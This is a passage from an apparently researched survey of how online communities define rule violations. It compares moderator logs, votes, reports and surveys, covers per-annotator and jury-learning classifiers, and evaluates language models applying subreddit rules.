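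The correction can't account for traits that the researchers didn't record, such as distrust of moderators. It also leaves out people who only read and people who have left. According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban from r/ChangeMyView. Members with more removals supported the rules less, so a survey of current commenters probably shows somewhat more satisfaction than a survey of everyone who had tried to take part would.

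### When moderators overrule each other

Moderators can't all be speaking for their community if they contradict one another. Alipour and colleagues' logs contain 4.3 million actions by 783 human moderators and 67 bots over five years, up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. About one in seven of these actions belonged to disputed cases, in which moderators of the same community took opposite actions.

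Most disputes appear to be humans correcting bots. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a human acted last, and in nearly all of those the human restored something the bot had removed. The paper also states that only 46% of disputed cases involved a bot and does not reconcile the two figures, but by either figure bots start many disputes.

When a person reverses a bot's removal, a developer who uses the last action as the label will get the human's decision. The bot removals that nobody reversed are more worrying. Bots took 44% of all the actions, and the log doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the removals that stood, so an unreviewed keyword match counts as a violation.

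Disputes were relatively common over trolling, harassment and brigading (when a group from one subreddit descends on another), which all depend on intent. Moderators rarely disputed removals for formatting, because anyone can check it, for example by counting the characters in a title.

When one human moderator reversed another, the one who prevailed had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct less competent colleagues. We would also expect this if junior moderators were reluctant to overrule senior ones, whoever was right. The difference is also small compared with moderators' average tenure on Reddit's larger subreddits, which Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) report is more than four years in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*. Seniority is therefore only a weak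 reason for a developer to prefer one moderator's labels to another's.

### Language models on disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict the final decision. They took 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals in each half. Six models received each comment with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and answered "approve" or "remove". The researchers scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

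| Type of case | Llama 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only, undisputed | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Dispute involving a bot | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Dispute between humans | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Bot involved, undisputed | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50 if approvals and removals were equally common, so the best of these three models did barely better than chance on disputes between humans. Even on undisputed human decisions, it did not do well. Undisputed cases involving a bot were just as hard as disputes between humans. Disagreement among moderators can't explain that, but unreviewed keyword removals might, because a model that classifies text by its meaning can't predict which strings of letters were on a list.

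The models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, but greater capability helps only if the text contains information about the outcome. To measure how much it contains, the researchers trained a smaller model on these cases and compared the probabilities it gave to the true outcome with and without reading the comment. One comment that moderators removed said, "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Reading it lowered the model's estimate of the chance of removal from 50% to about 7%. The text was misleading, and the reason for the removal was presumably elsewhere, such as in the conversation or the author's history.

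Disputes between humans were harder than undisputed human decisions on this measure as well. Alipour and colleagues call such cases inherently difficult and suspect that better models may not be enough. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the comment and the rules often don't contain enough information to predict the decision. None of the models saw the surrounding conversation, which most moderators say they regularly check, so we can't tell from the experiment how well a model would do with the same evidence as the moderator.

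All 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so a knitting forum might have far fewer disputes. Treating the last action as the truth also makes whoever acted last right by definition. And "undisputed" often means that only one moderator acted, so the logs don't show disagreements that would have arisen if a second moderator had looked.

### Votes and reports

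Members' votes on comments give some evidence of their own views. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes this voting as "distributed moderation", because votes affect how visible a comment is. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) uses highly upvoted comments to infer what communities value, much as other researchers have used removals to infer what communities forbid.

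Many more people vote than moderate, but a downvote may only mean that the reader disagreed. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) cites research finding that people who deliberately engage with opposing views used less hostile language than others but got fewer upvotes from their home communities. A classifier that treated unpopular comments as violations could penalise people for being civil to the other side.

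A comment can also be unpopular because it is long or dull. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) gave five Reddit moderators a tool that uses past scores to predict how well a community will receive a post. The tool had marked as undesirable four of the 13 posts that the moderators said they would like to reward. One moderator said that high scores may favour whatever is quick to consume, while good content takes longer to engage with. Thirteen posts is a small sample, and a post that deserves no reward is not a violation. But the mismatch is a reason to doubt that scores reflect what moderators, or the members who read carefully, want from a community.

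Votes and rules also cover different things. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compared what earns upvotes with the rules of five subreddits, and found that most of the rules were prohibitions and none explained how to make a desirable contribution. Most low-scoring comments have probably broken no rule.

Reports bear more directly on the question, since the person reporting a comment usually names the rule they think it broke. But if a thousand people read a comment and two report it, we don't know whether the other 998 thought it was fine, disliked it but didn't bother to report it, or didn't know the rule. Reports are anonymous, and a few determined people can produce a lot of them. Reports can also influence the removal data. One of the reasons for removal in Alipour and colleagues' logs was "removed with 10+ reports", so a classifier trained on those logs would partly learn what the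 most active reporters dislike.

On r/ChangeMyView, the people who report comments seem to think more like moderators than other members do. Moderators upheld four in five reports under Rule 1, but the two members who judged each comment both wanted it removed in only about one case in eight. A developer who used reports to represent the members would therefore probably get something closer to the moderators' view.

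### Surveys and what members say in public

A survey is the most direct way to learn what members think, because people who would never have reported the comment answer the same question. It is also expensive. Two answers per comment were enough to estimate how members' opinions relate to moderators' decisions over hundreds of comments, but too few to label each comment reliably.

Researchers have also studied members' public remarks about their moderators. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* classified 3.8 million posts and comments about how communities are run. In an average community, 11% were positive, 32% negative and 57% neutral. People are more likely to write about a removal that annoyed them than about one they agreed with, so the negative share doesn't measure how many members are unhappy.

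Comparisons between communities are more useful. Weld and colleagues found that in most types of community, those that removed more content also had more negative talk about moderators. In news communities, however, negative talk was about ten percentage points less common where moderators removed 2–3% of content than where they removed under 1%. Members who come for news may want moderators to remove low-quality posts. The study was observational, so other differences between the communities could explain the pattern. It also can't show whether members agreed with a particular removal.

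### Members who keep quiet

Any public evidence of members' views may leave out people who expect others to disagree with them. Political scientists call this the spiral of silence. People who think they are in a minority say less, which makes their view look rarer than it is and discourages others who share it from speaking. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) tested for this in twelve political subreddits. They asked 58 members about topics such as abortion and military spending, and kept only the opinions that the participants thought the subreddit should allow.

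Participants said they were likely to post their opinion in about half of cases when they believed that most members agreed with them, but in 28% when they believed that they were in the minority. The gap was smaller for upvoting, which is anonymous. They said they were likely to upvote someone else's comment expressing their view in 83% of cases when they felt in the majority and 65% when they didn't. With other factors held constant, the difference in upvoting was not statistically significant. Votes may therefore capture some opinions that comments miss.

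Participants who felt in the minority were also less willing to post in subreddits where moderators removed more submissions. Heavy moderation might make people afraid to speak, or something else about those communities might. If moderation is the cause, a developer can't rely on comments in a strictly moderated subreddit to check whether its moderators represent the members, because the moderators have influenced which members speak.

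This was a small study of what people said they would do, and it concerned political opinions rather than cruel jokes. But the same fear could help a running joke continue when most members privately dislike it.

### The case for deferring to moderators

Moderators can see removed comments and earlier warnings that members can't, and may recognise a mild remark as the latest in a long campaign against somebody. In the r/ChangeMyView pilot, they also agreed with one another more than members did, which helps people know what to expect.

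Moderators also have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. In extreme cases Reddit can shut down a subreddit or replace its moderators, as Alipour and colleagues note, whereas a survey respondent who votes to keep a comment risks nothing.

I think the best argument for moderators is that they protect the community's purpose. One comment removed under Rule 1 began, "I don't really have anything to disagree with you on." That is unobjectionable, and a member judging it alone might well let it stand. But r/ChangeMyView exists so that people can hear the case against their opinions, and hundreds of such comments would bury the arguments. A member can therefore consistently support the rule and want to spare nearly every comment that breaks it. This may partly explain why Rule 1 had some of the highest support and the lowest correlation.

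Newcomers make the problem worse. If a subreddit grows quickly, people who joined recently for entertainment can outnumber those who built it, and the majority view can change even if no regular changes their mind. Koshy and colleagues accept that moderators may reasonably put long-standing members first in this case.

### The case for the members

Members of a subreddit rarely choose its moderators. Some communities hold elections, but often the existing moderators invite new ones. Members do choose to join, and on r/ChangeMyView they mostly support the rules, but this is a rather weak form of consent if they don't know how often moderators enforce those rules. They thought that moderators removed 39% of the comments reported under Rule 1, when moderators actually removed 80%. Members who find out can leave, but the moderators keep the subreddit's name and audience.

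It also seems unfair to punish somebody for breaking a norm that most members would not have known to apply. Koshy and colleagues cite a survey by Jhaver and colleagues of people who had recently had a post removed from Reddit. About 60% considered the removal unfair, and 73% said they had not suspected it was coming. People are poor judges of their own posts, but participants in the r/ChangeMyView survey were judging strangers' comments and they couldn't predict the moderators well either.

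Finally, members far outnumber moderators. If a violation means a breach of members' shared expectations, a sample of members is better evidence than the opinion of whichever of 19 moderators was on duty. This argument is strongest for rudeness, because members are the ones insulted. It is weaker for rules that protect the community's purpose, because the harm comes from many comments together and a member sees only one at a time.

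Sometimes moderators overrule members on purpose. One r/ChangeMyView moderator said that the team adopted the rule against accusations of bad faith because so many users disagreed that such accusations were inherently rude. The rule may well improve the discussions, but a classifier trained on removals under it would learn a standard that moderators introduced to change members' behaviour, so it would be a mistake to describe its output as the community's view.

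Moderators can thus deserve the final say even if their decisions are poor evidence of what members think. A judge's rulings are likewise binding even when most of the public would have decided otherwise, so they are not a reliable measure of public opinion. A developer building a tool to help moderators apply their standard can use their decisions as labels, preferably after excluding bot removals that nobody reviewed. The developer would have to ask members what they consider a violation before claiming that a model can predict it.

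### Juries and expert panels

A jury of members could share the work of deciding. Koshy and colleagues think this would suit r/ChangeMyView, where members like the rules but not how moderators apply them, and where busy moderators can't each review every comment. They cite two experiments on such juries. Fan and Zhang found in 2020 that people considered juries' decisions more just than an algorithm's, but Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that people considered expert panels more legitimate than juries.

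The results are compatible, since people could prefer juries to software and experts to both. But they concern how legitimate a process seems, and a process that seems legitimate can still produce bad decisions. Experts in general also differ from a subreddit's moderators, who may have got the role by volunteering early rather than through expertise.

How a jury reaches its verdict also matters. Hu and colleagues found that juries that discussed a case decided more consistently than juries that simply voted, though discussion takes more work. On r/ChangeMyView, the two members who judged a comment gave opposite answers about 30% of the time, so the choice of method would often change the outcome.

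The choice of jurors would also affect how often a jury agreed with the moderators, whether the jurors were real people or simulated by a model. Active members of r/ChangeMyView supported the rules more than occasional ones did, and members with more removed comments supported them less. An organiser might naturally exclude anyone with a record of violations. The resulting jury would agree with the moderators more often, partly because the moderators' past decisions had determined who could sit on it.

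## Training a model on a chosen group's judgements

A jury of members could not vote on every comment on a busy site, but a model might predict how each member would vote. It needs training data that records who gave which label, and majority voting discards that information.

### Three ways to train without merging labels

Let yᵢⱼ be annotator j's label for comment i, with 1 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation". The model outputs a probability p that the label is 1. The usual loss function, written ℓ(y, p), is cross-entropy, which equals −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, so confident mistakes cost the most. Ordinary training keeps only the majority label mᵢ for each comment and adjusts the model to minimise

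Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ, pᵢ)

The simplest alternative is to train on the distribution of labels. If qᵢ is the share of annotators who called comment i a violation, the training procedure minimises

Σᵢ [qᵢ ℓ(1, pᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) ℓ(0, pᵢ)]

When a model is trained to predict the share of annotators who call a comment a violation, and 38% of them do, the loss is smallest if the model outputs 0.38. Training on the majority label would push the output towards 0. Training on the share teaches the model how divisive a comment is, but not who objects to it.

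Training on distributions also works when nobody knows which annotator gave which label. Xu, Theune and Braun, in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, compared it with training separate models on different annotators' labels. On tweets labelled by anonymous annotators, the distribution model came closer to the real split of opinion, with a cross-entropy of 0.76 against 0.97 (lower is better). On conversations with chatbots, where the data identified all eight annotators, the separate models did better, with a cross-entropy of 0.68 against 0.98. The second dataset was also much smaller, which may have hurt the distribution model.

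A second approach, which Orlikowski and colleagues also used, gives the model one output per annotator. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used a shared component f, which turns the text xᵢ into a list of numbers, and a small final layer gⱼ for each annotator. Training minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, gⱼ(f(xᵢ)))

where j runs only over the people who labelled comment i. Everyone's labels improve f, but only annotator j's labels adjust gⱼ. For a new comment the model predicts a label for every annotator, including those who labelled nothing like it, and the developer can then combine the predictions in any way.

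Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, about three to a post. Their shared model beat one trained on majority labels even at predicting the majority label, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. Eighteen separate models scored only 53.5 and took about seven times as long to train. One likely reason the shared model did better is that majority labels can be inconsistent. If one group of three annotators objects to a phrase and another group doesn't, two nearly identical posts get opposite labels, even though each annotator was consistent.

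The spread of the predictions also matched the annotators' real disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did, so a platform could use the spread to decide which comments to send to a human moderator.

With thousands of annotators, a separate layer for each becomes impractical. The third approach therefore makes the annotator an input. Each person gets a list of numbers eⱼ, which training adjusts along with the rest of the model, and everyone shares one final component g:

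Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, g(f(xᵢ), eⱼ))

Annotators who label alike end up with similar lists of numbers, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's, much as a streaming service recommends films. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) shows how to add background details such as age and nationality. The model joins three lists end to end, one each for the text, the annotator and these details, and passes the result to its final component.

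### Jury learning

With any of these models, someone still has to decide whose predicted labels should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Jury Learning* that whoever runs the classifier should make that choice openly. They point out that an ordinary classifier already has an implicit jury, the people who happened to label its training data. In the dataset they used, Kumar and colleagues' ratings of social media comments, that jury was 74% white.

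Their system works as follows:

1. A model of the third kind predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment, from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). Its inputs are the text, the individual annotator and the groups that the annotator belongs to.
2. The moderator fills twelve seats by describing who should sit in each, for example a Black woman or a conservative.
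3. The system draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit the descriptions.
4. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. A result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.
5. It looks for the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the result.

Drawing many juries prevents a few odd or badly predicted jurors from deciding the outcome, though it can't correct an error that affects most jurors. It also shows the moderator how many of the 100 juries would have disagreed.

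For the last step, let sₖ be the predicted rating from group k, nₖ the number of seats it has now and nₖ* the number it would have on the new jury. The system minimises Σₖ (nₖ − nₖ*)², provided that the new seats add up to twelve and the new average, Σₖ nₖ*sₖ / 12, falls on the other side of the threshold. If moving a single seat reverses the verdict, the moderator knows that it depended heavily on the choice of jury.

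The jury's make-up can also vary with the comment. A moderator might give six of the twelve seats to women whenever a post mentions #MeToo. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) suggests that a forum for parents could reserve eight seats for parents. Changing the jury requires no new labels or retraining. In ModelCitizens, by contrast, the preference for the target group is built into the training labels.

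On comments it was not trained on, the model predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

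### What moderators did with it

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, most of them from Discord, to design a jury for an imaginary platform after reading some of its comments. The moderators could specify each juror's gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, leaving out two whose moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone".

The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high on these juries as in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Thirteen of the moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten had prioritized groups attacked in the sample comments.

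On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. As we would expect, annotators disagreed more about the comments whose outcome changed. Two annotators picked at random disagreed about those comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

However, the 14% is probably an overestimate of how much the moderators' choices mattered, because the system differs from the standard classifier in how it makes predictions as well as in whose judgements it uses. It would presumably have reversed some decisions even with a jury that matched the original dataset. The 14% also doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The system did predict the chosen jurors' ratings much more accurately than the standard classifier did (an average error of 0.62 against 1.05), so a moderator who wants those people's judgement will get something closer to it. The platform was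 imaginary, so the study couldn't test whether a real community would have accepted the juries.

### One comment under five rules

In the community of 100 people, 80% of the target group's 30 members and 20% of the other 70 call the comment a violation. Even if a model predicts every vote correctly, the verdict still depends on how the votes are combined.

| Rule | Votes for "violation" | Verdict |
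|---|---|---|
| Majority of all members | 38% | No violation |
| Jury of twelve, six from the target group | 50% on average | Tie |
| Jury of twelve, eight from the target group | 60% on average | Violation |
| Majority needed in both groups | 80% and 20% | No violation |
| Majority needed in either group | 80% and 20% | Violation |

With eight jurors from the target group, the expected number of votes is 8 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 7.2 out of twelve. A single jury would reach the required seven votes only about 70% of the time, so it helps to draw many juries and take the median. If three of the eight seats went to other members, the average would fall to 45% and the verdict would reverse.

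Averaging ratings, as jury learning does, can give a different answer from counting votes. If the 38 members who object all rate the comment 3 out of 4 and the other 62 rate it 0, the average is 1.14. This exceeds the threshold of 1, so the comment counts as toxic even though most members see nothing wrong with it. Averaging reflects how strongly people feel, which a majority vote does not, but it also gives more influence to people who exaggerate.

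The members' opinions are the same in every row of the table, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one row to another. If a violation is whatever most members would call one, the first rule is right by definition. Someone who thinks the people a comment attacks should have more say will prefer the jury with eight of them, but will have to explain why eight is fairer than six. Requiring a majority in both groups prevents one group from having a comment removed on its own, but it also lets the 70 members whom the comment doesn't target block a removal that most of the other 30 want.

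The choice of rule also affects how much the choice of people matters. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, reused Kumar and colleagues' data, in which respondents had rated how toxic each comment was and said whether it should be removed. They simulated 20-person moderation teams with different make-ups and calculated each group's "protection", meaning the reduction in the toxicity that group perceived. The table shows how far the gap in protection moved in favour of the first-named group when its share of the team rose from 10% to 90%.

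| Who must agree to a removal | Women and men | LGB and other users | Black and white users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12.0 points | 10.7 points | 11.4 points |
| At least three of five | 11.1 points | 8.9 points | 10.5 points |
| At least four of five | 5.1 points | 3.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Any one of five | 33.0 points | 32.4 points | 32.1 points |

A team's make-up mattered most when any one of five people could have a comment removed, and least when four had to agree. Majority voting made it harder for small groups to get equal protection. With one reviewer per comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual users were as well protected as others once reviewers from those groups made up about 40% of the team, but under a majority vote of five the share had to be about 70%. A team that mirrored the population would include far too few of them for equal protection under either rule.

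These figures probably overstate how well moderators protect their own group. Only about five people rated each comment, so a small group's opinion of a comment often comes from a single person. In the simulation, that person may also be the moderator who decides whether to remove it. So some of what looks like moderators protecting their group may be individuals removing comments they personally dislike.

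### Choosing the jury badly

One objection to jury learning is that people can choose a jury to get the verdict they want. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and say that a practitioner who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They propose that platforms publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. People could then contest an exclusion, as lawyers in American courts can when the other side removes a juror for an impermissible reason.

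Gordon and colleagues also accept that a platform might use its jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame, and they insist that the organisation remains responsible for what its classifier does. Their more general defence is that the alternative is a jury nobody chose deliberately. This is a good answer to anyone content with ordinary classifiers, which have the same problem in a less visible form. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks people, not software, should judge contested comments, and they say their argument is meant for cases where improving the software is better than removing it.

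Chen and Lee favour jury learning. Proportional representation left Black and LGB users with the least protection in their simulations, so they see promise in a method that lets people set the proportions deliberately and test the consequences. But a moderator can choose jurors only from the people in the dataset. For example, a moderator can give six seats to regulars of r/RoastMe only if some of them have labelled comments and the dataset identifies them as regulars.

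### People with few labels and people with unusual views

The five rules were easy to compare because every vote was known. A real model has to predict most votes, sometimes from very little data. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues applied their method to Reddit comments labelled for six emotions, it did worse than majority-label training on four of them. Of the 82 annotators, 29 had labelled fewer than 1,000 training comments, and some had never used a particular emotion label, so their layers had no examples of it to learn from. With only the 53 most active annotators, the method did better than majority-label training on four emotions, though most of the differences were small. Annotators in the jury learning dataset typically labelled about 20 comments each.

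One remedy, used in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), is to cluster annotators by how often they agree and then model each cluster. This did better than both majority voting and modelling every annotator separately, and it needed less computing than the latter. However, everyone in a cluster gets the same predicted opinion. This is a milder form of the ecological fallacy, since the clusters at least reflect how people actually labelled.

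A large comparison from October 2026 suggests that models may have more trouble predicting people with unusual opinions than people with few labels. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. Within a dataset, the algorithms were not significantly worse at predicting people with fewer labels, but they were worse at predicting people who disagreed more often with other annotators. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the square of the rating scale's range. On a 100-point scale, that increase would raise a model's typical error from 20 points to about 25.

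The study was correlational and compared people within one dataset, so it doesn't show that 20 labels per person would be as good as 1,000. The result may also partly reflect careless annotators, whose random labels no algorithm could predict. But if even some of the people who often disagree are sincere, the models are least reliable for the dissenters a chosen jury is supposed to include.

Chen and Lee found a related problem when they filled in missing votes with a model similar to jury learning. The model reproduced each group's overall removal rate almost exactly, but on the most toxic comments it predicted differences between groups that were only about half as large as the real ones. Six other designs did no better. After they corrected the predictions to fit each group's observed behaviour, the model recovered 69% to 81% of the differences.

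An error of that size could change a verdict. Suppose a model correctly predicts the overall 38% support in the community of 100 but halves the gap between the groups, predicting 59% support in the target group and 29% among everyone else. The jury with eight of its twelve members from the target group would then average 49% instead of 60%, and would no longer find a violation, which is the same answer the community's majority gives.

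*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared jury learning with newer methods on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, the data Gordon and colleagues had used when they introduced it. The later test differed in that only 40% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so the model often had no earlier labels from the person it was predicting. The researchers' own model did best on this dataset for every demographic group. It sends each prediction to a few specialised sub-networks, chosen partly by the annotator's background, so it may predict better for people it has little data on.

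### Simulated jurors

The jurors in jury learning are predictions about real people who have labelled other comments. Language models prompted to play jurors would be cheaper, though Xu and Jurgens doubt that they are good substitutes. Xu, Derricks and colleagues tried this to fill gaps in their data and found that the models' labels matched human ones only moderately well. Whether adding these labels to the training data helped, and how best to add them, depended on the dataset.

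Better prompting hasn't solved the problem either. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) reports that models still performed better for some personas than for others under every method tested. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) cites research in which simulated annotators could miss the nuances of minority views. A jury assembled to represent a minority might therefore vote according to other people's ideas about that minority.

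Language models do better when given a real person's labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, put examples of labels into the prompt and found that the model could predict individual annotators' judgements effectively. Combining these predictions also gave competitive estimates of how opinion would divide. The model itself needs no training, so a small community could try this with modest resources, but it would first have to persuade some members to label comments.

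Even an accurate prediction of someone's vote is a poor substitute for their taking part, because a predicted juror can't ask what a comment was replying to or change their mind after hearing another juror. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only jury selection and voting from real juries, not deliberation. They also worry about privacy, because a diverse jury may require records of sensitive facts such as annotators' sexual orientation. They suggest warning annotators that someone might be able to recover this information from the model.

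### Scoring a model without one right answer

Testing these models against majority labels would defeat their purpose, because a correct prediction of a minority's view would count as an error. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that used two other tests. In one, models predict how the annotators' labels will be split, and in the other, which label each annotator will choose.

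A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it correctly predicts that 38 of the 100 members will call the comment a violation, but predicts that all 38 are outside the target group. It is then wrong about 48 people, including every member of the target group who objects. The second test is more important for jury learning because any jury that gave seats to the target group would include these errors.

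The first test has other weaknesses. If five people labelled a comment, the recorded share can only be a multiple of 20%, so a model that correctly predicts 38% will seem slightly wrong. Cross-entropy is also hard to interpret because a perfect prediction doesn't score zero. The best possible score is about 0.66 for a comment that divides people 38 to 62, and 0.33 for one that divides them 10 to 90. A model tested on divisive comments will therefore look worse than an equally good one tested on easy comments. Xu and Jurgens cite research from 2024 that found cross-entropy may also penalise errors unfairly and hide real differences between models.

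Averages over annotators can mislead as well. A model that predicted "no violation" for everyone in the community of 100 would be right for 62% of members, but only about 20% of the target group. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal this gap, but the developer would still need to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness evaluations in the field report disparities without defining what would count as fair.

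Researchers can also ask people which output they find more reasonable. Xu, Theune and Braun did this with ten examples from each of their two datasets, and participants preferred the model trained on distributions to the one trained on majority labels. But readers may find an estimate plausible without knowing whether it matches what the annotators thought.

The most direct check is to compare a predicted jury with a real one. Gordon and colleagues came close to this with 550 comments that ten annotators had each rated. The model's predicted average for those ten people differed from their real average by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Nobody had chosen these annotators as a jury, so a community would need to repeat the test with members who fit the seats on its own jury. It would also need to use comments that people dispute, because almost any jury would agree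 about the rest.

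## Giving a model the community's written rules

To predict how members would judge a comment, a developer needs labels from some of them, which most communities have never collected. But many communities do have written rules. A developer can give these to a model along with each comment and ask whether the comment breaks one. If the moderators reword a rule, the model gets the new wording with the next comment and doesn't need to be retrained.

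### From a community's name to its rulebook

An early version of this idea gave the model only the community's name. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, collected 20,137 comments that Reddit moderators had removed while publicly citing a rule, and 31,875 comments that had stayed up in the same discussions. They sorted the rules into nine types, such as incivility, spam and format, and trained a classifier for each type. In one version, they put the subreddit's name in front of the comment so the classifier could learn how that subreddit's moderators behaved.

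Adding the name raised the scores, most of all for harassment. One comment in r/classicwow, a subreddit about a video game, called another member a "stupid idiot". The classifier labelled the comment as harassment until it was given the name, then changed the label to incivility, the rule the moderator had cited. r/classicwow has no separate rule against harassment, so its moderators use the civility rule for both. Of the 154 false alarms about harassment that the name corrected, 106 were incivility violations. The name therefore often helped the classifier predict which rule the moderators would cite, rather than whether they would remove the comment.

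A classifier that relies on community names is of little use for a community that wasn't in its training data. Park and colleagues therefore also trained a model that takes a comment and the text of one rule as input and predicts whether the comment breaks that rule. In principle, such a model can apply a rule written after it was trained.

In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) gave their model, ModQ, the community's whole list of rules at once. One version marks the stretch of text that contains the broken rule. The other scores every rule against the comment and picks the highest. During training, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules and left some out, so that the model couldn't learn which rule number is usually the answer.

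The researchers tested ModQ on Reddit and on Lemmy, a network of independently run forums that publish their moderation logs. The Lemmy logs let them match each removal with the rules in force at the time. The version that scores every rule distinguished removed comments from others with an F1 of about 0.86, slightly better than an updated version of Park and colleagues' classifier. Scores were lower on 20 communities and 20 rules held out of training, but ModQ still outperformed the older models in nearly every category. Its most common error was failing to flag a comment that moderators had removed.

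### Policy prompts

ModQ is small enough to train on a home computer's graphics card, but the training still requires thousands of past removals. A large language model can follow instructions without that training, so a developer can give it the rules as a policy prompt and start immediately.

Early results were poor. In *LLM-Mod* (2024), GPT-3.5 judged 744 posts against the rules of nine subreddits. It passed 92.3% of the posts that complied with the rules but caught only 43.1% of those that didn't, according to Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* Three quarters of the violating posts were artificial, either written by the *LLM-Mod* researchers or generated by GPT-3.5.

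Developers have since built models specifically for this purpose, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in 2025 and anyone can download. A developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about it and returns a label with an explanation (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*).

Policy prompts can work well for a general rule. Chou and colleagues gave seven models the definitions of rude, intolerant and threatening posts that Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, uses in moderation. With a one-sentence definition of "rude", the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91% of posts, while human reviewers agreed with one another on 83% to 92%. But the researchers drew the unlabeled posts at random from the whole site, and most random posts are easy to judge, so this was an easier test than applying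 a community's own rules in the middle of an argument.

### PluRule

In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 13,371 violations in 1,989 subreddits, which together had 2,885 different rules and nine main languages. They paired each violation with a comment from the same discussion that moderators had left alone. The model reads the subreddit's description and rules, the original post and the conversation leading up to the comment. It then picks the broken rule from a list that includes "No rules broken". That is the right answer for half of the comments, so a program that always gave it would score 50%.

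OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 58%. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model, scored between 45% and 52% with the same information.

One test comment comes from an r/santamonica argument about redeveloping a hotel. One member said hotels bring in customers and tax revenue. Another replied, "You must work for Dell", accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel, and called him "a right wing a-hole". The moderator cited the subreddit's rule against calling people paid shills just because they disagree with you. GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors" instead, because of the insult.

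The model's reasoning was weak, since the rule protects other members and the insult was about Dell. But accusing a neighbour of being on somebody's payroll is disrespectful, so its answer is defensible. PluRule counts it as wrong, although GPT-5.2 correctly recognised that the comment broke a rule. A moderator who wanted help finding bad comments might have been satisfied.

GPT-5.2 chose the right rule for 43% of the violating comments and "No rules broken" for 73% of the compliant ones. The 43% figure doesn't separate violations the model missed from those it assigned to a similar but wrong rule. Comparing 58% with 50% also understates the model's usefulness, because the program that scores 50% never catches a violation. If violating comments counted double, GPT-5.2 would score 53% and the program 33%.

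The false alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 comments in a community are violations. A model with GPT-5.2's success rates would match about 21 of them to the right rule and wrongly flag about 260 of the other 950. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because PluRule's compliant comments come from discussions where someone else broke a rule, and most comments on Reddit are easier to recognize as compliant. Even so, few moderators would let such a model remove comments by itself.

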